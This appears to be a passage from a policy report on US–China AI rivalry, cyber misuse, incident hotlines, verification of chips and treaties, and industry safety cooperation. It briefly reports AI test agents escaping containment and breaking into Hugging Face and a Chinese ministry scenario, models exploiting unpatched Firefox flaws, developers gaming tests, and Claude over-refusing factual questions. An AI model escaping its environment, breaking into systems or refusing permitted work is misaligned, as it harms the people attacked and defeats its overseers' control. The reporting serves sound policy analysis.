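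In May the WannaCry attack used EternalBlue to spread between computers, lock their files and demand payment. It reached about 150 countries and forced British hospitals to cancel appointments. NotPetya, which followed in June, combined EternalBlue with other techniques and caused damage that the White House later estimated at more than $10 billion. The United States had kept EternalBlue for use against its adversaries, but the American and British governments blamed two of those adversaries for the attacks: North Korea for WannaCry and the Russian military for NotPetya.

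A state seeking an advantage over its rivals has a reason to keep a software flaw secret instead of reporting it to the company that can fix it, which leaves everyone who uses the software at risk. A government seeking dominance in AI might similarly keep secret a powerful hacking model, or a collection of flaws it had found. Gan's externality applies here too, because the government gains the advantage but suffers only part of the harm if the tool leaks.

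EternalBlue is useless against a computer that has been updated to fix one flaw, but a stolen AI model could go on to find other flaws and so do harm for longer. However, a model is much larger than an exploit, which should make it harder to steal, and it needs expensive computers to run, which should limit who can use it. The NSA also collects exploits for ordinary intelligence work, so even a government with no interest in dominating AI would probably keep some.

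The delay between a fix and its installation, which made WannaCry so damaging, may now be more dangerous. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could work out how to attack flaws in Firefox by studying security fixes that the developers had published but not yet delivered to users. It produced working attacks on six releases for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker with such a model may no longer need a state's secret tools.

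### What restricted access achieves

Advocates of a secure lead have a fairly strong case on misuse, because a leading developer that keeps its models closed can decide who gets the most dangerous functions. Anthropic allows only vetted organisations to use Mythos 5, a version of Claude Fable 5 without its cybersecurity safeguards. OpenAI also limits access to the strongest hacking functions of GPT-6 Astra. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* notes that both companies require organisations to register before using their most capable models for cybersecurity work.

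These limits deny attackers a real advantage. In Irregular's tests, Astra completed nine of 10 simulated attacks and GLM-5.3 completed three of 13, although the two sets of tests differed. In Z.ai's own figures, released in August without independent verification, GLM-5.3 matched Mythos 5 at finding flaws but was well behind at exploiting them.

| Z.ai's reported results | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
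| Finding and confirming flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

Anthropic found a much smaller gap in September. In its tests, GLM-5.3 developed working attacks in 12 percent of attempts and Mythos in 14 percent. The American government estimated that GLM-5.3 was about four months behind leading US systems, while Epoch AI estimated six or seven. If the lower figures are right, Anthropic's restrictions will have kept comparable abilities from the public for only a few months.

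A lag of a few months can still be useful if defenders get access first. AISI describes it as preparation time. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports a spike in disclosed software flaws after Claude Mythos appeared, which is some evidence that defenders use this time. Each flaw a company fixes is one fewer for later attackers to exploit, provided users install the fix. The NSA did the opposite when it kept secret the flaw that EternalBlue exploited.

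Leading companies can keep their models closed, but a competitor can undo that protection by publishing an open one that is nearly as good. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that when several groups could release a dangerous technology, the one least worried about the risk decides the outcome for all of them. Policy may also favour open models. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* reports that the White House's voluntary framework for reviewing models' hacking risks apparently covered closed models but not open ones.

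So a larger lead would reduce misuse by outsiders for longer, as Aschenbrenner hopes. If all the companies near the frontier agreed to restrict the same functions, the effect would be similar, and no company would need to be far ahead. Neither approach would stop the leader from misusing the functions it kept for itself, as Katzke and Futerman fear.

### Whether access makes people dangerous

The evidence so far mostly concerns hackers who already had some skill. Biological weapons are a different problem because making one requires difficult laboratory work. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that the chance of an engineered pandemic is proportional to the number of people with the skills and equipment to make one, and that AI could increase that number by orders of magnitude. If they are right, publishing a capable model too early could be disastrous even if almost nobody wanted to misuse it.

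Tests of AI models give some reason for concern. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* finds that models outperform PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols and answering questions about experiments that have gone wrong. But good written advice doesn't necessarily give a beginner the practical skill to do the laboratory work.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether AI models help novices with laboratory work. One group could use AI models and the internet, and the other could use only the internet. Both attempted tasks that together resembled the work of producing a virus from its genetic material. In the AI group, four of 77 people (5.2 percent) completed the main series of tasks, compared with five of 76 (6.6 percent) in the internet group.

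This trial is useful evidence against the assumption that access to a strong model turns a novice into a bioweapons maker. But with so few successes in either group, it could easily have missed a moderate benefit from AI, and the AI group did slightly better on most of the individual tasks. The models dated from mid-2025, so the result may not apply to those of late 2026. We also can't infer from it how much a model would help a trained biologist, who would need less practical instruction and might ask better questions.

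The trial means that faster release driven by rivalry does not automatically lead to more biological attacks. A country or company that releases a model six months early adds to this danger only if the model removes an obstacle that would otherwise have stopped an attacker.

### Crime that needs no race

Most people who misuse AI have motives unrelated to who leads in it. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* divides hostile online activity into stealing from individuals, extorting money from organisations, and pursuing national aims. The first two are crimes for profit, and they would continue even if AI companies stopped competing. The cult Aum Shinrikyo used no AI in its 1995 chemical attack on the Tokyo subway, which killed 13 people and seriously injured 5,800.

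People who are not racing can also build tools that lend themselves to misuse. Hendrycks and colleagues describe researchers who took an AI system built to design safe medicines and changed it to search for toxic molecules. Within six hours it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical weapons, including the nerve agent VX. Drug designers would want AI that designs medicines whether or not the United States and China were competing, so slowing the race would not remove this source of danger.

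Rivalry can change how soon criminals get better tools, how much they pay for them and how well defenders have prepared. Suppose rivalry brings forward the release of a model that is good at hacking by a year. This causes additional harm if companies would have spent that year fixing the flaws the model can exploit. If they would have done nothing until the attacks began, the same crimes would have happened a year later without the rivalry.

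The market that NDTV describes shows that a middleman may care little about where a tool comes from. A Chinese startup with about 10 employees sold hacking software to at least four groups, charging 300,000 to 500,000 yuan (about $44,500 to $74,000). Its staff asked ChatGPT for help with decrypting stolen Signal messages. At least one customer's activity overlapped with that of a group the US Justice Department links to the Chinese government, so state rivalry may have provided some of the demand. But the startup's motive was profit, and it used an American closed model for a job that a Chinese open model might have done as well.

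## Cooperation between governments

Neither the United States nor China can legally force the other's companies to guard their models or slow down, so the two governments would have to agree to restrain both. Possible agreements range from a promise to call each other after an accident to an agency with inspectors inside every large data centre. Modest agreements are easier to reach, but they don't reduce the benefits of winning, so governments that sign them have as much reason to race as before.

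### Incident warnings

Under a warning agreement, each government agrees to tell the other quickly when an AI system has done serious harm across a border, or may be about to. To do this, a government has to find out promptly what happened inside its own companies and be willing to admit it. If one of the American test agents that escaped in the summer of 2026 had broken into a Chinese ministry, a call within hours might have persuaded Beijing that the break-in was an accident and not an attack. Governments could also warn each other about misuse, for example if criminals had stolen a model. A government could cheat by saying nothing or by describing a deliberate attack as an accident, and the other side often couldn't tell.

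The United States and China agreed to set up such a channel at a summit in Washington in September 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the nearly identical texts that the White House and China's State Council published afterwards. Both announce a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. The American text uses "super intelligence" (SI), Trump's preferred name for AI, and commits to the next exchange "by November 2026", while the Chinese text uses "AI" and "in November 2026". According to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026), the White House also said the two sides had agreed to call the technology SI, but the Chinese text doesn't use the term.

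Neither passage defines an incident. Berkowitz points out that it is unclear which incidents would justify using the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents, which governments negotiated within months of the Chernobyl disaster, is much more specific. It requires a country to give notice if a radioactive release may cross a border and affect safety abroad, and to report when and where the accident happened. For AI, the two governments would have to decide whether incidents include the theft of a model, or an agent's escape from a test if it harms nobody abroad.

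Governments would also have to take each other's calls. In February 2023, after an American fighter jet shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart.

Trump had lowered expectations before the summit. Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents* quotes him as wanting to leave SI "exactly where it is" and claiming that China wanted the same. During the visit, Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

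US treasury secretary Scott Bessent described the plans more fully in a speech on 10 November. In prepared remarks quoted in The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and keeping people in charge of them. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik, adds that the channel should let either side warn the other promptly about serious incidents. Neither account of the speech defines an incident.

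Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. News reports say the leaders and their delegations talked, but mention no separate session of the new dialogue. In September, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) had suggested that the promised "next exchange" probably meant this summit. If so, the two governments met their deadline for that exchange without holding technical talks.

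Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Bessent told the broadcaster CNBC that the leaders had agreed that people should always take part in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This may be one of the guardrails that Trump mentioned the next day, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks contains the agreement. The reported agreement is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons.

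The promise is meant to prevent accidents, such as a false alarm that sets off an automated attack. It doesn't stop a government from deliberately using AI to do harm, so long as a person gives the order. It would also be very easy to break. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that without clear limits on which decisions people must make, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. An outsider can't see whether an officer weighed a recommendation or simply approved it. Rendall and colleagues have similar doubts about several countries' assurances about human control of nuclear weapons.

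The chip dispute continued throughout these talks. Days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its restrictions on China's access to AI technology, and China threatened countermeasures. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, said the two governments would find it easier to make progress on farm trade than on AI or chip controls (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December.

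### Exchanging test methods

Governments could also show each other how they test models for dangerous abilities. Some tests concern misuse, such as whether a model will help someone make a pathogen. Others concern accidents, such as whether an agent tries to get out of a restricted environment. Sharing these tests requires more openness than setting up a hotline, because a good test reveals what its designers know about the danger.

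In *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*, Lawder (2026) reported for Reuters that in May 2026 the two governments were planning a protocol on best practices for keeping "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. Rivals can agree most easily on preventing this kind of misuse, because neither wants terrorists to have a better weapon. The September passages on AI don't mention such misuse, and none of these plans restricts what the governments themselves may do with AI. Bessent also said in May that keeping the United States' lead was "of utmost importance", and that Beijing was interested in talking about guardrails because of that lead.

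A government can cheat in an exchange of tests by sharing old ones and keeping the best secret, or by testing a weaker model than the one it uses. A developer that knows the tests can train its model to pass them. Tests can also help a rival improve, since a good measure of hacking ability shows engineers which changes make a model better at hacking.

Countries on good terms already compare their methods for testing AI models. Britain, the United States, Japan, the European Union and others formed an international network of government AI safety institutes in 2024, and its members have run the same tests on the same models to learn why their results differ. China was not a founding member, but the British and American institutes can examine Chinese models such as Kimi K3 without China's help when the developers publish the weights. China cannot do the same with the strongest American models,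 whose weights are not public, so it may have more to gain from an exchange.

The United Nations offers a wider forum with even fewer obligations for its members. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts to summarise the evidence on AI, and an annual dialogue on governing it, to be held in Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel can inform governments but can't prescribe policies, and its remit excludes military uses. It could therefore give rival governments a common account of accidents and criminal use of AI, but not of misuse by armed forces.

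### Joint safety research

When rival governments do research together, their scientists have to work with each other, and each government worries about giving away sensitive information. A joint project could also advance dangerous capabilities or give one side an opportunity to harm the other. In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Ben Bucknall and colleagues (2025) examine these risks subject by subject and conclude that verification mechanisms and shared protocols may be suitable for joint research.

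Verification methods let one party to an agreement check that another is keeping it, for example by confirming how a data centre has used its chips. Both sides have to trust these methods, which is a good reason to develop them together, and doing so reveals little about how to train a better model. Protocols are agreed procedures, such as the steps a laboratory should take before it gives an agent access to the internet. Experts can write these without disclosing anyone's model weights or training methods. The Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities that scientists from several countries drew up in 2025, also includes work of this kind.

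Other safety research is harder to separate from capabilities. Researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback partly to make AI follow human intentions. In this method, people rate a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers they prefer. It also made chatbots far more useful, and so more valuable to sell. A rival that received a better method of this kind would get a system that was both safer and more capable. Sharing detailed tests of biological knowledge raises a different problem, because the tests can show which steps in making a weapon experts find hardest.

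Joint research can reduce both accidents and misuse, depending on its subject. One side can cheat by learning from its partner while withholding its own best results. If the two have chosen the subject well, the honest partner loses little, because it would have wanted its rival to know its findings anyway. A particular risk of verification research is that someone who helps design a monitoring device may learn how to fool it.

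The usual precedent is the American decision to tell the Soviet Union about permissive action links, which keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. The United States had begun fitting these locks to weapons in Europe in the early 1960s, and could explain the idea without revealing how to build a more powerful bomb.

This precedent shows that a state may help its main enemy with safety during an arms race. People usually cite it in discussions of accidents, but many of the launches that the locks were meant to prevent would have been misuse, such as those by a rogue officer or a thief. The nearest equivalent in AI is protection for model weights, but an intelligence agency might object to sharing it with a rival because it would also keep out the agency's own spies. The locks didn't slow the arms race, as both superpowers kept building weapons.

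### Limits on development

To slow the race itself, governments would have to limit what their developers may build. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents an unusually strict draft agreement, in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence until researchers know how to make it safe, which could take decades. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, whose leaders argued in the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would cause human extinction.

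The limits are based on the amount of arithmetic that developers use to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP):

- Above 10²⁴ FLOP, the agreement prohibits training.
- Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer needs the coalition's approval and must accept monitoring.
- Below 10²² FLOP, a developer needs no approval.

The upper limit is low enough to rule out training another model like GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023 and trained with about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 20 times the limit. People could go on using current AI. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system, and because better algorithms let developers do more with the same amount of computing. Because algorithms can improve, the agreement would also restrict research that advances towards superintelligence or would make the agreement harder to enforce.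 Inspectors would check for forbidden research through interviews and whistleblowers.

A limit on chips supports the limits on training. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored facility. An H100 can do roughly 10¹⁵ useful operations a second in training, so 16 of them would take about a week to reach the lower limit and about two years to reach the upper one. A hidden group of 1,000 chips would reach the upper limit in 12 days and, at the same price per chip, would cost about $31 million, which is very little for a state. Inspectors would need to notice small numbers of missing chips as well as the giant data centres that satellites can see.

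Scher and colleagues propose reaching the full agreement in stages. The coalition would have to locate existing chips, follow new ones from the factory and monitor how their owners use them. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the chips. Later, devices built into the chips might do some of this work, so the coalition could permit more uses with fewer inspections. A council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would govern the agreement and could change the limits.

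This option does more than the others here to remove the incentive that makes competition for dominance dangerous, because neither country would be allowed to build superintelligence. It would directly address accidents with future systems and keep stronger tools from future criminals and governments, but it couldn't recall the open weights that criminals already have. The council would also give the United States and China joint control over everyone else's AI, which other countries might reasonably see as dominance by two states instead of one.

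The obvious way to cheat is to train a model in secret. The coalition would respond by imposing sanctions and, as a last resort, acting to disrupt the project. Such disruption would resemble the sabotage in Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's deterrence proposal and carry a similar danger of war.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge several costs. The world would go without some beneficial AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspections might expose secrets, and the controls could help authoritarian governments. They also say the political will doesn't exist. They think the design would work technically if governments adopted it now, but that new training methods could weaken it. They estimate that a pause by the United States alone might last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by only the United States and China might last a couple of years. Their case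 for such strict limits depends heavily on their belief that misaligned superintelligence is likely and that no slower, supervised form of development would be safe enough.

### A shared institution

Governments would have to give a permanent international agency some authority over their own companies. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) bases its design on nuclear institutions. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) promotes peaceful nuclear technology and inspects facilities to check that countries aren't diverting material into weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) obliges countries without nuclear weapons not to acquire them, in return for help with civilian nuclear power.

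An International AI Agency, the counterpart to the IAEA, would share the benefits of AI and check that countries were regulating frontier developers properly. National regulators would do most of the oversight. A company would give notice before a very large training run, currently one above about 10²⁶ FLOP, and might eventually need permission. It would also have to protect its model weights and let independent testers examine the model before release. Protecting weights mainly prevents misuse, while advance risk assessments and independent tests could also prevent accidents.

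Belfield expects the agency to develop gradually:

1. Governments run their first tests of frontier models.
2. The network of AI safety institutes grows.
3. Countries use international AI summits to agree on safeguards.
4. The agency starts to monitor whether countries apply the safeguards.
5. Inspectors try out audits of data centres.

A Secure Chips Agreement, the counterpart to the NPT, would give countries a reason to join, because only those whose regulation the agency had certified could import the most advanced chips. Governments would first give each chip a unique identity and enter it in a registry. They would then record every change of owner and carry out random audits, and later add monitoring features to the chips themselves. Belfield notes that for many steps in making AI chips, only one to three companies can do the work, whereas each of the nuclear goods that exporting countries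 control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. Chips should therefore be easier to control at the source than nuclear goods.

| | Scher and colleagues | Belfield |
|---|---|---|
| Aim | Halt progress towards superintelligence | Supervise frontier development as it continues |
| Key training limit | Prohibition above 10²⁴ FLOP | Extra scrutiny above about 10²⁶ FLOP |
| Who oversees it | A council led by the United States and China | An agency that checks national regulators |
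| Pressure to comply | Sanctions and, as a last resort, disruption | Loss of access to advanced chips |

Several arrangements that Belfield's design relies on have weakened since 2024. American companies had to notify their government about training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP only because of a 2023 executive order, which the government reversed in January 2025 (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*). The summits also became less useful for agreeing on safeguards. At the Paris summit in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration.

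Access to chips is also a weaker incentive than it was, because China makes its own and the United States has sold it some advanced American ones without asking for inspections in return. A country could cheat by giving its regulator little power, smuggling chips or turning to a supplier outside the agreement. The design also builds on American export controls. Under it, the United States and its allies would lead a joint project to develop frontier AI, and agreements with adversaries would wait until the final phase. Chinese officials might see this as a plan for American dominance that includes inspections.

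In July 2025, Chinese Premier Li Qiang called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. China presented it as a way to coordinate rules and help developing countries share in the technology. Great powers would give up much less by joining it than by joining Belfield's agency, because they wouldn't have to let anyone inspect their data centres, and they would have few commitments to cheat on. The organization might reduce accidents and crime by spreading good practice, but it could also spread Chinese models and influence, and it wouldn't restrain the most advanced work of either the Chinese or the American government. It is hard to imagine the United States joining, given Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation".

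### Checking chips and data centres

Any serious limit on development needs verification, since a few months of secret progress could be valuable. Inspectors need to know where the chips are, whether any are missing, and what the known ones are being used for.

New chips are the easiest to count because so few factories make them. Finding the millions that companies have already bought is harder. Scher and colleagues suggest combining sales records and compulsory reports with intelligence work, whistleblowers, short-notice inspections and measurements of electricity use. Each method covers gaps in the others. Electricity use should reveal a very large data centre, but 1,000 chips might draw only one or two megawatts, a load that a factory could easily conceal.

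Once chips are in a registry, inspectors can check a random sample instead of every chip. If a country had secretly diverted 1,000 out of a million registered chips, or 0.1 percent, the chance of finding at least one of them in a random sample of n chips would be 1 − 0.999ⁿ. A sample of 3,000 would give inspectors about a 95 percent chance of detecting the diversion. This works only if inspectors choose the sample freely and the registry is complete, because sampling would miss any chips that the country had never declared.

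The hardest part is establishing what a chip has been doing. Belfield describes a proposal by Yonadav Shavit to send coded challenges to randomly chosen chips. A chip busy with an undeclared training run would fail to reply in time. The auditor would learn only whether the chip was in use, not what it was calculating. Shavit also suggested that chips could occasionally save a record of the model they are training. A developer would declare how it had trained the model, and inspectors could repeat a small part of the training to see whether the record matched.

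Nobody has shown that such methods work against a determined state. Scher and colleagues want tamper-resistant devices inside the chips, but the coalition would still have to develop them. At first, inspectors would try to distinguish training from inference, which means running a finished model. Reinforcement learning makes this harder because the model spends much of its training producing answers, which looks like inference from outside. Developers may also learn to train across many small sites. And as algorithms improve, runs within the limit will produce more capable models each year.

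Governments could work on these problems before they are ready for a treaty. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends that even a centralised American AGI project include a team to develop verification technology and work with other countries on standards. A government racing to build AGI would then still have a way to stop if it found that it couldn't do so safely. Bucknall and colleagues include this work among the subjects they consider suitable for rivals to share.

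The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 shows how rivals can test an inspection method together. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but the United States hadn't ratified it, partly because American officials doubted they could measure Soviet explosions accurately from abroad. The Americans wanted to bury a cable near the bomb and calculate the size of the explosion from how fast the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviet Union preferred earthquake sensors. In August 1988, Soviet scientists took measurements at an American test in Nevada, and in September American scientists did the same at a Soviet test in Kazakhstan.

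The two governments signed detailed verification rules in 1990, and the treaty came into force that December. They had already shown that foreign scientists could take measurements at some of the most secret sites in either country without learning how the weapons worked. An AI version might let each side monitor one training run in the other's data centre, using equipment that both had examined. That would be harder than measuring an explosion, because inspectors would have to monitor months of computation, and much of what they saw could help them copy the model. The nuclear treaty took 16 years to come into force, even though it let both sides go on testing below the limit and the Soviet leader in the last few years was unusually cooperative.

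The Biological Weapons Convention shows what can happen when a treaty has no inspection system. It came into force in 1975 and prohibits countries from developing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped to negotiate it, but in the early 1970s, while governments were signing it, the Soviet leadership was secretly expanding its biological weapons programme. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, many of them in laboratories that claimed to do civilian research.

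In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western governments couldn't prove otherwise. The world learned much more after a senior scientist defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military had caused the outbreak. The military's work was preparation for misuse by a state, but the deaths it is known to have caused were accidental. The government covered up the accident because it had promised not to do such work.

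This history is a strong argument against any AI treaty that relies on promises. It also suggests that inspecting buildings wouldn't be enough, since a government could disguise a forbidden training run as ordinary commercial computing, much as the Soviet Union could disguise its programme as legitimate medical work. Insiders revealed what satellite images had not shown, which supports the emphasis that Scher and colleagues put on interviews and whistleblowers. AI is easier to inspect in one respect, because a government that wants 1,000 more advanced chips has to get them from one of a few manufacturers, while a laboratory can grow a stock of anthrax from a tiny sample.

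## Cooperation between companies

American AI companies have begun to test each other's models and warn each other about attackers, neither of which requires a treaty. They find it much harder to agree on how fast to develop AI. A company can gain by breaking such an agreement, and American law may forbid making one.

### Five conditions for cooperation

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, all then at OpenAI, ask when competing companies would each do an acceptable amount of work on safety and security. They define cooperation as keeping up that work, so two cooperating companies can still compete for customers and try to build the better model. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, but acknowledge that latecomers do better in some markets.

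A company in this position should be careful when

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d

Here *p* is the chance that the company's rival will be careful. The company gets *a* if both are careful, *b* if only it is careful, *c* if only its rival is, and *d* if neither is. Each of the five conditions changes one of these numbers. OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) illustrates several of the conditions with examples from other industries.

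- **High trust** raises p. Companies can build it by showing each other how much they spend on safety.
- **Shared upside** raises a, for example if customers pay more for products from an industry with a good safety record.
- **Low exposure** raises b. When the European Union required lead-free solder, a manufacturer that complied lost little if a competitor didn't, because the competitor couldn't sell there.
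- **Low advantage** lowers c. A company that ignores the USB standard gains nothing, since its plugs won't fit most devices.
- **Shared downside** lowers d. After the Three Mile Island accident damaged trust in all nuclear power, American operators created the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to evaluate their plants.

Suppose two AI companies have each finished a model and must decide whether to delay its release by three months for safety tests. Each expects to earn $100 million if both delay, $20 million if it delays alone, $80 million if it releases alone and $60 million if both release immediately. Releasing alone earns less than a joint delay because an untested model may fail in public. Each thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other will delay. Every row after the first changes only one of these numbers.

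| Condition | What changes | Value of delaying | Value of releasing | Trust needed to delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Nothing | $60m | $70m | 67% |
| High trust | Chance that the rival delays rises to 80% | $84m | $76m | 67% |
| Shared upside | Joint delay earns $130m | $75m | $70m | 44% |
| Low exposure | Delaying alone earns $50m | $75m | $70m | 33% |
| Low advantage | Releasing alone earns $50m | $60m | $55m | 44% |
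| Shared downside | Joint release earns $30m | $60m | $55m | 33% |

Any one of the five changes is enough to make the company delay. If the company distrusts its rival, low exposure and shared downside help most, because they change its payoff when the rival releases. A company that thinks its rival is only 40 percent likely to delay would itself delay under low exposure or shared downside, but would still release under shared upside or low advantage.

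Trust can't solve the problem if releasing alone pays too well. If releasing alone earned $120 million, the company would do it even when certain that its rival would delay. Somebody would then have to change the payoffs, perhaps by fining companies that skip the tests.

Askell and colleagues recommend four strategies. Companies and others can correct false beliefs, such as the belief that rivals' interests conflict more than they do. They can work together on shared research problems, open more of their development to outside scrutiny, and reward high standards or penalise low ones. Askell and colleagues suggest that rivals open up to scrutiny a little at a time, so that each has less to gain by cheating at any one stage.

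### What companies already share

The Frontier Model Forum is a non-profit industry body whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had agreed to voluntarily share information about threats, weaknesses in their models and worrying new capabilities. It also funds independent safety research. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) notes that the forum has published very few details of how the sharing works, so outsiders can't tell how many warnings members have exchanged or whether any warning stopped an attack.

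Members also have a reason not to report weaknesses in their models. A company that does so helps its competitors avoid the same mistake, and it may worry that they will tell customers about the weakness.

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each used their internal safety tests on the other's public models, and both published the results that August. Anthropic found that OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more likely than Claude to help simulated users with clearly harmful requests, including some about biological weapons. OpenAI found that Claude refused up to 70 percent of the questions in some tests of factual accuracy. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but gave more false answers.

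These results are useful, partly because a competitor has no reason to overlook a model's faults. Their effect is less clear. OpenAI reported that GPT-5, which it also released that August, resisted misuse better, but the tests came too late to have influenced that model much.

Felstead points out that the exchange covered only models already available to the public. The break-ins of 2026 happened during training and testing, so such an exchange would have missed some of the models involved. To catch such problems earlier, a company would have to let its main competitor examine an unreleased model, which would probably reveal some trade secrets.

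### A letter, a plan and an accord

On 28 July 2026, shortly after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, employees of leading AI companies published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and later 1,324, according to a blog post by the programmer Simon Willison. The signatories include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Fortune, 2026).

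The letter asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". It says that society may need "the option to buy time" (quoted in Reece, 2026). The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that the letter doesn't ask anyone to stop or pause.

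By signing the letter together, employees of rival companies showed that they shared a worry, as the first of the four strategies recommends. But signing required no sacrifice from the companies and did not change their payoffs. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, according to thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, so it was less of a revolt than it might seem. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the letter's wording.

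In September, Amodei went further and proposed a plan with three steps:

1. Every frontier developer gives outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. They check whether it keeps its safety promises, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress".
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

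Amodei thinks a pause made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous AI from the weak models of the time. He now believes an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. The second step matters more for the race, because in Gan's model restraint by one laboratory brings only about a quarter of the benefit of a rule that binds all three.

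Altman promised that OpenAI would also adopt embedded evaluators. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk supported the call but thought research was unlikely to slow. He suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. That would keep some dangerous tools from criminals, but it wouldn't prevent accidents inside the companies.

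Amodei's plan also assumes that the United States will stay ahead. He wants tighter limits on China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the Chinese newspaper Global Times, which called the plan an attempt to preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Amodei would reply that a slowdown that let China overtake the United States would be worse. American companies can cooperate closely with each other while their country competes for dominance, and the Chinese government may see their cooperation as hostile.

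The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs* lists the signatories as Trump, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Amodei and Musk, who signed for xAI. Each company promises four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and how well aligned they are, during both training and use. These cover cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats, and hacking by the models themselves.
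2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal team and the outside auditor.

The accord's steps are voluntary for now, though its text, quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*, says it "may make sense" to turn them into law one day. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord contains no penalties and no limit on speed. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no single method of testing, although the companies will meet regularly to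 set standards.

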